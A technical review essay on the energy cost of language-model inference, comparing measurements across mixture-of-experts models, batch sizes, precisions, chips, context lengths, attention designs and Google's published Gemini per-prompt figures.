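In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE, an MoE model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with 8 GB of memory. With its weights compressed to about 4 bits, OLMoE averaged 0.96 J per output token, 2.1 times as much as the dense Llama 3.2 1B at 0.45 J. Choosing the experts took under 9% of the time spent in the MoE layers, so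 the routing arithmetic did not cause the difference. They conclude that on such devices, energy depends on total parameters rather than active ones.

That conclusion is too strong. OLMoE has nearly seven times as many parameters as the 1B model but used only about twice the energy, almost the same as the dense Gemma 2 2B (0.93 J). Its memory use also reached the board's limit, so the operating system moved some data into compressed swap space.

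The reported energy figure is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. OLMoE generated 22.9 tokens per second at an average of 8.5 watts, or 0.37 J per token. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 1B gives 0.34 J. Even at its peak power of 11 watts, OLMoE would have used only 0.48 J per token, so about half or more of the reported energy was probably used for something other than generating tokens. Alfarizy and colleagues state that they excluded loading the model, which leaves reading the prompt and moving data in and out of swap as possible causes. For generation alone, OLMoE may have used only 10–40% more energy per token than Llama 3.2 1B.

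An MoE model can use more energy than a dense one even when memory is plentiful. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the same OLMoE model on an H200 with 141 GB of memory, about ten times what its 16-bit weights need. The table gives joules per output token for ten-token replies, including the energy for reading the prompt.

| Requests at once | Prompt length | OLMoE (1.3B active, 6.9B total) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
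|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 22.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 512 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 |

For a single short request, OLMoE used 9.2 times as much energy as the 1B model and nearly four times as much as the 8B model. With 16 short requests, it used slightly more than the 8B model, and with 16 long ones, the 8B model used 2.2 times as much as OLMoE. The number of tokens the GPU processed together grew across these three cases, from about 500 to 8,000 to 33,000. Prompt length changed as well as batch size, so batch size alone doesn't explain the reversal. In the last row, most of the energy went to processing the prompts. For the 8B model, reading them and producing the first token used about 85% of the total.

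Vellaisamy and colleagues ran each expert as a separate operation in general-purpose research software. When there are few tokens to process, the GPU spends much of its time starting these small operations and waiting between them. In a larger batch, each expert processes more tokens per operation and per read of its weights. A dense model also gains from batching, but it has less of this overhead because it runs fewer, larger operations. Increasing the batch from 1 to 16 short requests cut OLMoE's energy per token by a factor of 12.6 and the 1B model's by a factor of 6.3.

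Better software removes much of the penalty even without batching. Yang and Armour served three MoE models and a dense 70B model on eight H100s using vLLM, one request at a time. Energy per token rose with active parameter count, from 9.8 J for an MoE model with 12 billion active parameters to 33 J for the dense model. This fits the calculation that a single request reads only the experts it uses. The result depends on all the weights fitting in fast memory. When Yang and Armour put two large MoE models on a single chip and kept 57% and 91% of their weights in slower processor memory, energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times the amount expected from their active parameters.

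An MoE model therefore suits a busy data centre, which has enough memory to hold it and enough traffic to keep its experts in use. A phone or small board usually has neither. The Jetson result may well hold for other small devices, but it is weak evidence of how much energy a large MoE model uses in a commercial service.

### Batch size

Chung and colleagues found that increasing the batch size could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. For Qwen 3 Coder 30B-A3B on one B200, the savings had nearly leveled off by a batch size of 512. For DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fit in memory. The model's 671 billion parameters take up so much memory that the batch reached the memory limit before the GPUs reached their compute limit.

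*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a much larger effect. Going from 1 request to 64 on one H100 cut energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47, not far below the factor of 64 that perfect sharing would give. The starting point explains much of the difference, since the smallest batch Chung and colleagues list in their comparison of number formats is 8, and much of the saving has already happened by then. In TokenPowerBench, Niu and colleagues started at 32 requests, and energy per token fell by a factor of only two to three between there and 1,024.

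Operators can't always choose the largest batch, because larger batches make each user wait longer for each token. A company that promises fast replies will use more energy per token than one running the same model overnight on a queue of documents. Differences in batch size alone could hide a difference in model size, since their effect on energy per token is as large as the gap between Qwen 3 30B-A3B and the dense 32B.

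### Lower precision

Besides halving weight traffic, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 lets recent GPUs do the arithmetic faster. It doesn't always save energy. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at the same batch sizes:

| Batch size | Cases where 8-bit used less energy | Change in energy, range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% |
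| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% |

The 8-bit versions need extra steps to convert and rescale numbers. At small batch sizes, these steps use more energy than the smaller weights save, and the GPU has too little work to benefit from faster 8-bit arithmetic. One model, Qwen 3 Coder 480B, used more energy in 8 bits at every batch size because a limitation in vLLM forced a less efficient way of dividing the attention work among GPUs, which left some of them waiting for others.

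Yang and Armour found a larger and more consistent saving. Across 28 matched pairs, the 8-bit version used 27% less energy on average with almost no change in test scores, and it used less in all but one pair. They kept their servers full and let the software set how many requests ran together. Smaller weights leave more memory for the KV cache, so more requests can run at once. A comparison at equal batch size leaves out this benefit. TokenPowerBench reports a similar saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B.

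### Chip generation

Chung and colleagues compared the lowest-energy configurations of the B200 and H100 that kept the delay between tokens within a set limit. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more. The largest saving was for Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which benefits most from the B200's larger memory.

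The older H100 tended to use less energy per token than the newer B200 when the delay limit was tight. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, two H100s could serve Qwen 3 30B-A3B with a batch of 128, while one B200 could serve a batch of only 64, and the two H100s together used less energy per token. A newer chip usually saves energy, but it may not for a particular service.

Changing the hardware barely affects how models rank by energy use. Yang and Armour ran the same set of models on four platforms from three GPU generations. A pair of A6000s used about twice as much energy as a recent RTX PRO 6000, but the models' energy rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means identical order). Comparisons between models on one chip should therefore usually hold on another, provided the models fit in memory on both, although absolute figures in joules do not.

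### Reasoning and chat

Among the language tasks in Chung and colleagues' data, energy use varied most with what people asked the models to do. Science questions with reasoning on used an average of 4,625 J per response, about 25 times the 184 J for ordinary chat. The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and each token took more energy.

Their figures for Qwen 3 32B make it possible to separate the causes of the 23-fold increase mentioned earlier. Answers averaged 627 tokens in chat and 7,035 in problem solving, a factor of 11.2. At the same batch size of 128, each token took 1.5 times as much energy in problem solving (0.312 J against 0.209), because it required reading a longer history. The larger batches possible in chat lowered its energy per token by a further factor of 1.4. Multiplying the three gives the whole increase:

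11.2 (length) × 1.5 (longer history) × 1.4 (smaller batch) ≈ 23.

These comparisons change the questions as well as the reasoning setting, and hard science problems usually need longer answers than casual chat. Yang and Armour kept the questions the same and switched reasoning on and off in 44 matched pairs. With reasoning on, energy use rose by 3.7 times on average. This probably understates the effect somewhat, because their limits on output length cut off 17% of the reasoning answers and only 3% of the others. Even so, 3.7 is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning itself than 25.

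Model size predicts energy per answer rather poorly when answer length varies widely. Across the models that Yang and Armour tested, the rank correlation between energy per attempt and active parameters was between 0.28 and 0.52, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 for the number of tokens generated. In one comparison of models with similar total parameter counts, IBM's dense Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning off, and scored slightly lower. Gemma's sparse experts account for some of the gap, and Granite's reasoning probably accounts for much of the rest.

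### Very large models and the number of chips

Large models need more chips, and the number of chips affects energy use separately from model size. When Chung and colleagues added GPUs without changing the batch size, energy per token rose in every case on B200s and in 93% of cases on H100s, because the chips spent time exchanging data and each had less work to do. But adding chips also adds memory, which can allow more requests to run at once. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B could run only 64 requests at a time on one H100 but 2,048 on two, and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200 had enough memory for the model, so adding a second only raised its energy use.

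The same model can use more or less energy per token depending on how well its weights fit in the available chips' memory, so it is hard to attribute the result for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to size alone. Its 8-bit version used as little as about 0.4 J per token on four B200s, because they had enough memory for large batches. Two B200s used less energy than four at the same batch size, but they ran out of memory before reaching a batch size large enough to match that figure.

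How engineers split a model across chips also affects its energy use. In TokenPowerBench, Niu and colleagues ran Llama 3 405B, Falcon 180B and a 480B Qwen model on 16 H100s, splitting each in three different ways. The best and worst splits differed by about 40 J per token under a standard load and more than 60 J under the heaviest. That difference is about a hundred times the total GPU energy per token that Chung and colleagues measured for the 235B model. Differences in batching, hardware and measurement boundary must account for much of this discrepancy, so combining the two datasets to plot energy against size would be meaningless.

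DeepSeek R1, at 671 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of these experiments. Yang and Armour stopped at 400 billion because larger models were beyond their computing budget. Developers have released the weights of some models with a trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a model that size would fit on one server with eight B200s, which has 1,440 GB of memory. At 16 bits, it would take up 2,000 GB and have to run across at least two servers, and the network between them would use part of the energy.

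Except for TokenPowerBench, the data-centre measurements in this section cover only the GPUs, or the GPU and its memory. This may not distort comparisons much when the models run on the same machine. Yang and Armour found that the rest of a GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor in one module, drew a nearly constant 77 watts and added about an eighth to the energy figure for most models. The omission matters more when one model needs a single GPU and another needs two full servers, because the larger system also has more processors, fans and network equipment.

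Holding the number of chips constant also skews the comparison. The TokenPowerBench results suggest that a 1B model on a four-GPU server leaves most of its capacity unused, which makes larger models look more efficient than they are. Giving each model the hardware that suits it best, as Chung and colleagues did, is closer to what an operator would do, but it compares whole deployments, in which model size is only one of several things that change.

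## Experiments on context length

Few energy tests have used inputs as long as today's frontier models accept. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) lists the input lengths in earlier studies, most of which stopped at 10,000 tokens or fewer. The longest prompts had about 55,000. In the data behind EcoLogits, a calculator for the energy use of online models, half the prompts had 44 tokens or fewer. EcoLogits estimates GPU energy from output tokens alone, which may be adequate for short questions but leaves out most of the computation when the input is a book or a code repository.

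### Inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens

Krupp and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-2603, an MoE model with 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active, at 16-bit precision on vLLM. They used three hardware setups (two H200s, four H200s and four H100s) and batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 15 configurations. In each configuration, they ran every combination of 20 input lengths (10,000 to 200,000 tokens) and four output lengths (500 to 2,000 tokens) 80 times. Each prompt began with a random string, which forced the server to process the whole input every time. Otherwise, it could have reused stored results from earlier prompts that started with the same text.

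For each configuration, they fitted GPU energy to an equation with five terms:

energy = a + b × I + c × I² + d × O + e × I × O

Here I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. All 15 fits explained at least 99% of the variation in energy. With two H200s and one request at a time, the coefficients in watt-hours were:

| Coefficient | Value | Main source of the energy |
|---|---|---|
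| a | 7.66 × 10⁻² | fixed overhead per request |
| b | 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ | weight arithmetic on the input |
| c | 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ | attention between input tokens |
| d | 5.67 × 10⁻⁴ | generating each output token |
| e | 8.59 × 10⁻⁹ | attending to the input for each output token |

For a reply of 500 tokens, the equation gives these figures in watt-hours:

| Input tokens | Fixed | Input, linear | Input, quadratic | Output | Output × input | Total |
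|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 200,000 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 3.99 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 5.9 |

Doubling the input from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens raises total energy use by about a quarter. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 multiplies energy use by 2.8, and at 200,000 tokens the quadratic term accounts for two thirds of the total.

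The quadratic term exceeds the linear one at about 35,000 tokens, but this figure is approximate because the fit doesn't separate the two terms cleanly. Dividing the linear energy coefficient by the matching coefficient for time implies that the two H200 GPUs drew about 1,690 watts, though their combined rating is only 1,400. The equation for time also puts the crossover at 28,000 tokens. The totals are more reliable than the individual terms, at least within the tested range. Since no input was shorter than 10,000 tokens, the equation is a poor guide to ordinary chat prompts.

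Attention overtakes the weights at a much shorter context here than in the calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, where the two were equal at a prompt of about 107,000 tokens. This is expected for a model with only 6 billion active parameters. Using fewer experts per token reduces the weight arithmetic but leaves attention unchanged, so attention makes up a larger share of the total. An MoE model can therefore use less energy than a dense one at every context length and still be more sensitive to context length.

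### Estimating a closed service from its response times

Mistral also sells access to the same model over the internet, on hardware that customers can't inspect. Krupp and colleagues tried to estimate the service's energy use from its speed. They sent it prompts of the same lengths, measured the response times, and subtracted the network delay, which they estimated by pinging the server every second. They fitted the same equation to these times and compared it with the time equations for their 15 local configurations. The closest match was two H200s serving one request at a time, so they used that configuration's energy equation as their estimate for the service.

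The two time equations differed by 1.87 seconds (root mean square across all input and output lengths), or about 12% of the service's average response time. But the gap is larger for some requests. With 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, the equations give 14.0 seconds for the service and 9.0 for the local machine. With 200,000 input tokens, they give 32.9 and 34.5. Mistral's service seems to take longer to write each token but to slow down less as the context grows, which suggests that it runs the model rather differently.

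A bigger problem is that response time doesn't determine energy use. A large server handling dozens of requests at once might answer each as fast as two GPUs handling one, while using much less energy per request. The three closest matches all had a batch size of 1, which is unlikely for a commercial service. In Yang and Armour's tests, serving one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token as running a full server, which gives some idea of the possible error. The estimate is probably too high, especially for short inputs and long replies, where batching saves the most energy. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that different hardware and serving arrangements can produce similar response times, and describe the result as an estimate that depends on the local machine's power use.

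### Are input tokens negligible?

*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about input length. Ruf and Detyniecki ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B on an A100, one request at a time, and compared vLLM with the standard Hugging Face software. To isolate prefill, they had each model write a single token. They then repeated the test with 128 output tokens and took the difference as the energy used for output.

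At a context of 112,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B running on vLLM used about 750 times as much energy per output token as per input token. Ruf and Detyniecki conclude that, with optimised software, the energy used for input tokens remains effectively negligible compared with that for output tokens, even at contexts above 100,000 tokens.

That conclusion doesn't follow even from their own ratio, because long prompts contain so many tokens. If an output token uses as much energy as 750 input tokens, a 112,000-token prompt uses as much as about 150 output tokens, which is a substantial share of the energy for a reply of a few hundred tokens.

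The ratio itself is also doubtful. With vLLM, they report that the model read the 112,000 tokens in 3.54 seconds, using 1,005 J. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. About 7 billion of its parameters take part in the arithmetic for each input token (the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back). An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the minimum times are:

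weights: 2 × 7 billion × 112,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 5 seconds

attention: 2 × 4,096 × 32 × 112,000² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 10.5 seconds

With the attention factor halved for prefill, as before, the total is about 16 seconds at the chip's peak speed, which real software doesn't reach. The 2.71 seconds reported for Qwen 2 7B is also too short, since the work needs about 13 seconds. The Hugging Face result for Llama, 25.54 seconds, is plausible because it implies about 60% of peak speed.

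Ruf and Detyniecki attribute vLLM's advantage to better memory management, but reuse of cached input is a likelier, though unconfirmed, explanation. Better memory management can reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data, but it can't make the chip exceed its peak arithmetic speed. Recent versions of vLLM reuse stored results by default, and Ruf and Detyniecki don't state whether they turned this off. They ran a warm-up pass before each measurement and made their prompts by repeating a base text and cutting it to length, so the warm-up or an earlier test with a shorter prompt could have left most of the results in memory.

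Their results for short prompts also suggest that the server reused stored work. At 1,000 tokens, they report a ratio of about 850, so reading the whole prompt took only 1.2 times as much energy as writing one token. It should have taken several times as much, because the prompt needs at least 45 milliseconds of arithmetic, whereas an A100 can read all the weights for an output token in about 8 milliseconds. One would expect a factor near 1 if the server had already stored nearly the whole prompt and only had to produce the next token. However, the server may have reused only part of the 112,000-token prompt, since the measured run took 3.54 seconds and should have taken far less if the whole prompt had been stored.

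The coefficients from Krupp and colleagues, who prevented reuse, imply that an output token takes about 104 times as much energy as a prompt token at the same context length. A 112,000-token prompt would then take as much energy as 1,070 output tokens, rather than the 150 implied by a ratio of 750. Ruf and Detyniecki's Hugging Face runs gave ratios of 220 for Llama and 160 for Qwen, much closer to 104 than to 750.

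### The ratio depends on batch size

All of these ratios come from servers handling one request at a time. Batching greatly reduces the energy per output token, but it saves much less energy per token when processing a long prompt, because the prompt's thousands of tokens already share each read of the weights and keep the GPU busy.

*From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) reports the largest set of relevant measurements, more than 32,500 on 155 models, including versions altered to test one feature at a time. Most prompts and replies had fewer than 1,000 tokens. On an A100, raising the input from 100 to 900 tokens while keeping the output at 100 multiplied energy use by 2.19 on average. Raising the output from 100 to 900 instead multiplied it by 11. Each added output token therefore used about eight times as much energy as each added input token.

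Caravaca and colleagues don't give the batch size for this comparison, but they must have run many requests together. They report 0.0137 Wh for a prompt to OPT-30B with 100 input and 100 output tokens. Reading that model's weights 100 times for a single user would take about 0.175 Wh by TokenJoule's A100 figures, nearly thirteen times as much.

Vellaisamy and colleagues report an intermediate case, in which Llama 3.2 1B ran on an H200 with 16 requests of about 4,000 input tokens each. It used 1.19 kJ to write ten tokens per request and 5.93 kJ to write 512. A straight line through these two points gives about 0.59 J per output token and 0.017 J per input token, so an output token took about 35 times as much energy as an input token.

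| Measurement | Requests at once | Input tokens | Energy per output token ÷ energy per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruf and Detyniecki, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM (doubtful) | 1 | 112,000 | 750 |
| Ruf and Detyniecki, Llama 3.1 8B, Hugging Face | 1 | 112,000 | 220 |
| Krupp and colleagues, Mistral-Small-2603 | 1 | 112,000 | 104 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4,000 | 35 |
| Caravaca and colleagues, average on an A100 | many | 100–900 | 8 |

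The models, hardware and input lengths differ, so batch size doesn't account for the whole decline. Still, the decline has a clear physical cause and also appears within a single study. Vellaisamy and colleagues cut energy use 6.3-fold by batching 16 requests with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17-fold with 4,000-token prompts. The replies were just ten tokens long, so nearly all the energy went to processing the prompts, and batching saved little.

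A calculator that ignores input tokens would therefore be more accurate for a private machine serving one person than for a busy data centre.

### What the SweetSpot measurements add

In *SweetSpot*, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues tested shorter inputs more systematically, using every combination of seven input and seven output lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They sent 1,000 requests at a time to each of 13 models. Energy per output token was lowest for 64-token inputs with replies of roughly 128 to 256 tokens. It was highest for 4,096-token inputs with 64-token replies, averaging 33 times the lowest value.

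Most of that 33-fold factor comes from dividing by output tokens, and shortening a prompt saves far less energy than it suggests. Falcon-RW 7B, the least efficient of the 13 models, produced 0.50 output tokens per joule in its worst case, where a request with 4,096 input and 64 output tokens used 128 J. In its best case it produced 18.78 output tokens per joule, and a request with 64 input and 256 output tokens used 13.6 J. The first request used nine times as much energy as the second but had 13 times as many tokens, counting input and output together, so it used less energy per token (0.031 J compared with 0.043 J).

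Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted energy to an equation similar to that of Krupp and colleagues, but added a term for the square of the output length. The new equation's average error was 1.79%, compared with 31.4% for an equation with no squared terms. They present the squared input term as the energy used by prefill, but the errors suggest that the squared output term accounts for most of the improvement. The simpler equation was off by 42–47% for models with multi-head attention, such as OPT, but by only 14–15% for the Qwen 2 models, which share keys and values most heavily. Sharing shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce the attention arithmetic, so a missing prefill term should have affected both kinds of model about equally.

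The two sets of measurements are compatible because the quadratic part of prefill becomes the largest term in Krupp and colleagues' equation only when the input exceeds 50,000 tokens.

### Energy per output token as the context grows

Longer contexts also increase the energy used in decode. Chkir and colleagues measured increases of 17–18% with multi-head attention and 3–4% with more compact caches as context grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens. They tested models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on an A100. These contexts are very short by current standards, and the test ran one request at a time, so reading the weights took most of the energy.

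Their batching tests show a far larger effect. The table, calculated from their measurements, shows how much energy per output token increases between the same two context lengths.

| Model | Attention | Main test, 1 request | Batching test, 1 request | Batching test, 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | multi-head | 18% | 19% | 146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | multi-head | 17% | 10% | 145% |
| Gemma 2 2B | grouped-query | 4% | 3% | 28% |
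| Mistral 7B | grouped-query, with window | 3% | 10% | 39% |

Batching shares weight reads across requests but not cache reads, so the cache accounts for more of the total energy use. In the multi-head models, energy per output token more than doubled when the context grew by the length of a long email. The compact designs kept most of their advantage.

The two columns for a single request should match, but they differ for Phi-3 Mini and Mistral. The absolute figures vary even more. With one request and a 128-token context, Gemma 2 2B used 2.33 J per token in the main test and 3.67 J in the batching test. Chkir and colleagues don't explain the difference. Increases of 3 or 4% are much smaller than this discrepancy, so the safest reading is that context had little effect on the compact models at batch size 1. The contrast at batch size 8 is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

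Krupp and colleagues' equation gives an energy use of about 2.4 J per output token with 10,000 tokens of context, 5.1 J with 100,000 and 8.2 J with 200,000. The AI model it describes uses latent attention, so energy use would rise with context length at a different rate in a model with a different design.

Long contexts can also reduce the energy saved by batching, because they fill the memory needed to process several prompts at once. Caravaca and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini with long prompts on two L4s, small data-centre GPUs whose KV cache had room for a little over 50,000 tokens. When a single prompt came close to filling the cache, sending several together saved almost no energy per prompt, because the server had to process them more or less in turn. The lost saving can be large. In their test of Llama 3.1 405B with 300-token prompts and replies, one request alone used 21.7 Wh, while 100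 requests together used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each.

In the same Phi-3 test, a single 50,000-token prompt used 3.25 times as much energy as a 300-token one. This ratio depends on how much energy the reply takes, and Caravaca and colleagues don't give the reply's length, so the ratio alone doesn't show that long inputs use little energy. Krupp and colleagues' equation gives a similar ratio, about 2.8, for the same change with a 500-token reply, although 300 tokens is well below the range they fitted. A server handling one request at a time spends so much energy on the reply that even a very long prompt makes the total only a few times larger.

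### Savings from attention designs for long contexts

Sparse, linear and hybrid attention should reduce the effect of context length on energy use. Few studies have measured this saving directly, and the clearest measurements come from very small models.

Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, compared three models of under a billion parameters on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. With an input of about 57,000 tokens, they measured:

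| Model | Design | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ordinary attention | 1,492 J |
| Falcon-H1 0.5B | hybrid of attention and state-space layers | 613 J |
| Mamba2 780M | state-space only | 370 J |

Below 16,000 tokens, the ordinary model used the least energy. GPUs handle its large matrix multiplications efficiently, while the state-space layers need many small steps that use the hardware less efficiently.

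The gap at 57,000 tokens probably overstates the energy an operator would save. Mitra and colleagues ran all three models in plain PyTorch, a general-purpose library, and they report that vLLM processed a 32,000-token prompt with the Qwen model in 0.72 seconds, compared with 1.25 in PyTorch. Such software would reduce the ordinary model's energy use, but support for the other designs was still experimental. State-space models may also give worse answers. In a comparison of somewhat larger versions, Mamba2 scored 36% on a standard knowledge test and Qwen scored 61%. The larger hybrid roughly matched or beat Qwen on two other tests and processed a 57,000-token prompt 2.8 times as fast.

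Researchers have mostly reported run time rather than energy for sparse attention. On the same hardware, time is a reasonable guide to energy during long prefills. Ruf and Detyniecki found that the A100's power levelled off at about 280 to 310 watts for contexts beyond 16,000 tokens, so energy use rose almost in proportion to run time. Time is a less reliable guide during decode, because a chip waiting for memory can draw quite different amounts of power.

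*Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) compares full attention with a sparse design that retrieves about 2,000 relevant tokens plus the 512 most recent, using one H800 GPU. Both took about the same time to read a 16,000-token prompt, and full attention was faster on shorter ones. With 512,000 tokens, the sparse design read the prompt in 5.0 seconds, compared with 67.0 for full attention, and wrote each token in 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 85.9. If both drew about the same power, the sparse design would use less than a tenth of the energy at that length.

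Other methods save much less. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) reports prefill speedups of 1.2 to 1.9 times at 128,000 tokens, depending on the hardware and the other methods combined with it. Decoding took just as long because the model still attended to the full cache when generating output.

In some sparse designs, including DeepSeek-V3.2, the main attention work grows in proportion to prompt length, but the scoring step still grows with its square, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes. Scoring needs far less arithmetic per pair of tokens, so the quadratic term should overtake the rest at a much longer context than in a model with full attention.

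Newer models combine linear layers with sparse ones. *LeapQuant* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about these models. It tested a method that speeds up only the linear layers, using 8-layer versions of the models and measuring only speed. In models that also have full-attention layers, the benefit shrank as the context grew, because full attention took up a larger share of the time for each step. In GLM-5.3-Flash, which has sparse layers instead, the speedup was 1.25 times at 4,000 tokens and still 1.23 times at 128,000. The sparse layers can't have slowed down much over that range, or the benefit would have shrunk there too.

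### When context dominates

Context length has little effect on the energy used to answer a short chat message. If Krupp and colleagues' equation held for inputs as short as 1,000 tokens, the terms that depend on input would contribute about 2% of the energy for a 500-token reply. Model size, reply length and batch size would determine nearly all the rest.

By the same equation, the terms that depend on input account for half the energy at about 33,000 input tokens for a 500-token reply and 48,000 for a 2,000-token reply. These thresholds apply to requests processed one at a time. If batching cut the energy for each output token to a tenth and left the input terms unchanged, context would account for half the energy at roughly 10,000 tokens, or a few chapters of a book. The tenfold cut is only an illustration, but Vellaisamy and colleagues and Chkir and colleagues both found that context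 matters more in larger batches.

The threshold also depends on the model. A dense model with many parameters uses more energy on weights for each input token, so its attention energy exceeds its weight energy only at longer contexts than in Mistral-Small-2603. In a model with sparse or hybrid attention, the quadratic term may never dominate, though a very long prompt still takes energy in proportion to its length. Reusing cached input also raises the threshold, because it removes most of the prefill energy.

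## Energy figures from services in use

The experiments on context length used inputs that researchers chose, so how much their results matter in practice depends on what people send to the models. A few companies have published average energy figures for their own services, which cover real traffic but mostly leave out how long the requests were. Some users have examined the logs on their own computers, which record the length of every request but not the energy it used.

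### Google's figure for Gemini

Google has published the fullest account of any company. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The figure covers every model involved in answering, including those that classify, rank and route prompts.

| Component | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators while working | 0.14 | 58% |
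| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Google's total is 1.72 times the energy of the accelerators alone. Epoch AI's multiplier for an NVIDIA system at peak load was 2.44. Their multipliers for the server itself are close, at 1.43 for Google and 1.53 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI then adds about 14% for network switches and management machines and a further 40% for cooling and power losses, while Google adds about 10% for idle machines and 9% for overhead.

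Google left out training, users' devices and outside networks. It also left out data storage and the data centre's internal network, where it estimated that a text prompt uses negligible energy.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the lower figure of 0.10 Wh for comparison with laboratory benchmarks. It counts only the accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The choice of data centres alone lowers the accelerator energy from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh. With everything else included, a prompt in those data centres used 0.17 Wh, so the service used about 1.4 times as much energy per prompt on average as it did at its most efficient sites. Elsworth and colleagues interpret this mainly as a difference in how busy the machines were.

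Both figures are below many published estimates. Elsworth and colleagues suggest this is because Google's models are more efficient than the open models used in most benchmarks, and because a large service can fill bigger batches. Nobody outside Google can check the first explanation, but the second fits the batching experiments well.

### What the median measures

To get its published figure of 0.24 Wh, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted up through their traffic until it reached half of all prompts. The figure is the average for the model at that point, not the median across individual prompts.

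This makes the result sensitive to which model handles the median prompt. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 2 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. If the large model handles 55% of prompts, the median by this method is 2 Wh. If the company then moves 10% of all prompts from the large model to the small one, the median drops to 0.2 Wh, even though neither model has changed and the service's total energy use has fallen by only 15%.

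Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, either by going to lightly used models or by containing many tokens. Those prompts would heavily affect a mean, so the median better reflects the energy used by an ordinary user's question. But it is a poor guide to the energy use of long contexts, since it was chosen partly to keep them from affecting the result. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts also would not give Gemini's total energy use.

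The paper doesn't give the models' names or sizes, or the number of tokens in a prompt or reply. Its figure therefore can't be converted into energy per token or used to show how energy use depends on model size or context length. The figure also excludes prompts that involve images or video. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that the paper never precisely defines a prompt. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, asks whether the figure includes web searches, long research tasks, or the standing instructions that a company adds to each request.

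The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that Google focused on the low impact of a single query when the real issue is the billions of prompts it handles. That is a fair criticism of the publicity, which compared the energy used by a prompt to nine seconds of television, but it doesn't affect the measurement. Google's figure reflects actual batch sizes and spare machines, which outside researchers have to make assumptions about.

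### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues also report that energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier, which multiply to about 32, and rounding can account for the rest. They mention Google's custom chips among the likely contributors but give no separate factor for hardware.

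A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that Gemini's median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is surprisingly high, given that Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out the same month. Either outside estimates for that period were far too low, or the model serving Gemini's median prompt used an unusually large amount of energy. If the second is true, part of the fall came from correcting that unusually high use, and other companies may have had less room to improve.

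The factor of 23 is also hard to interpret. Elsworth and colleagues list several techniques behind it, including mixture-of-experts designs, lower precision, speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts several tokens for a larger one to check), and distillation (in which a large model trains a smaller one, such as Gemini Flash, to take over much of its work). Some of the other techniques reduce the energy a given model needs, but distillation replaces the model with a smaller one. If that replacement accounts for most of the factor of 23, the fall is evidence that smaller models use less energy, not that models of a given size became 23 times more efficient. The change in the median model could even have come from routing more prompts to a model that already existed.

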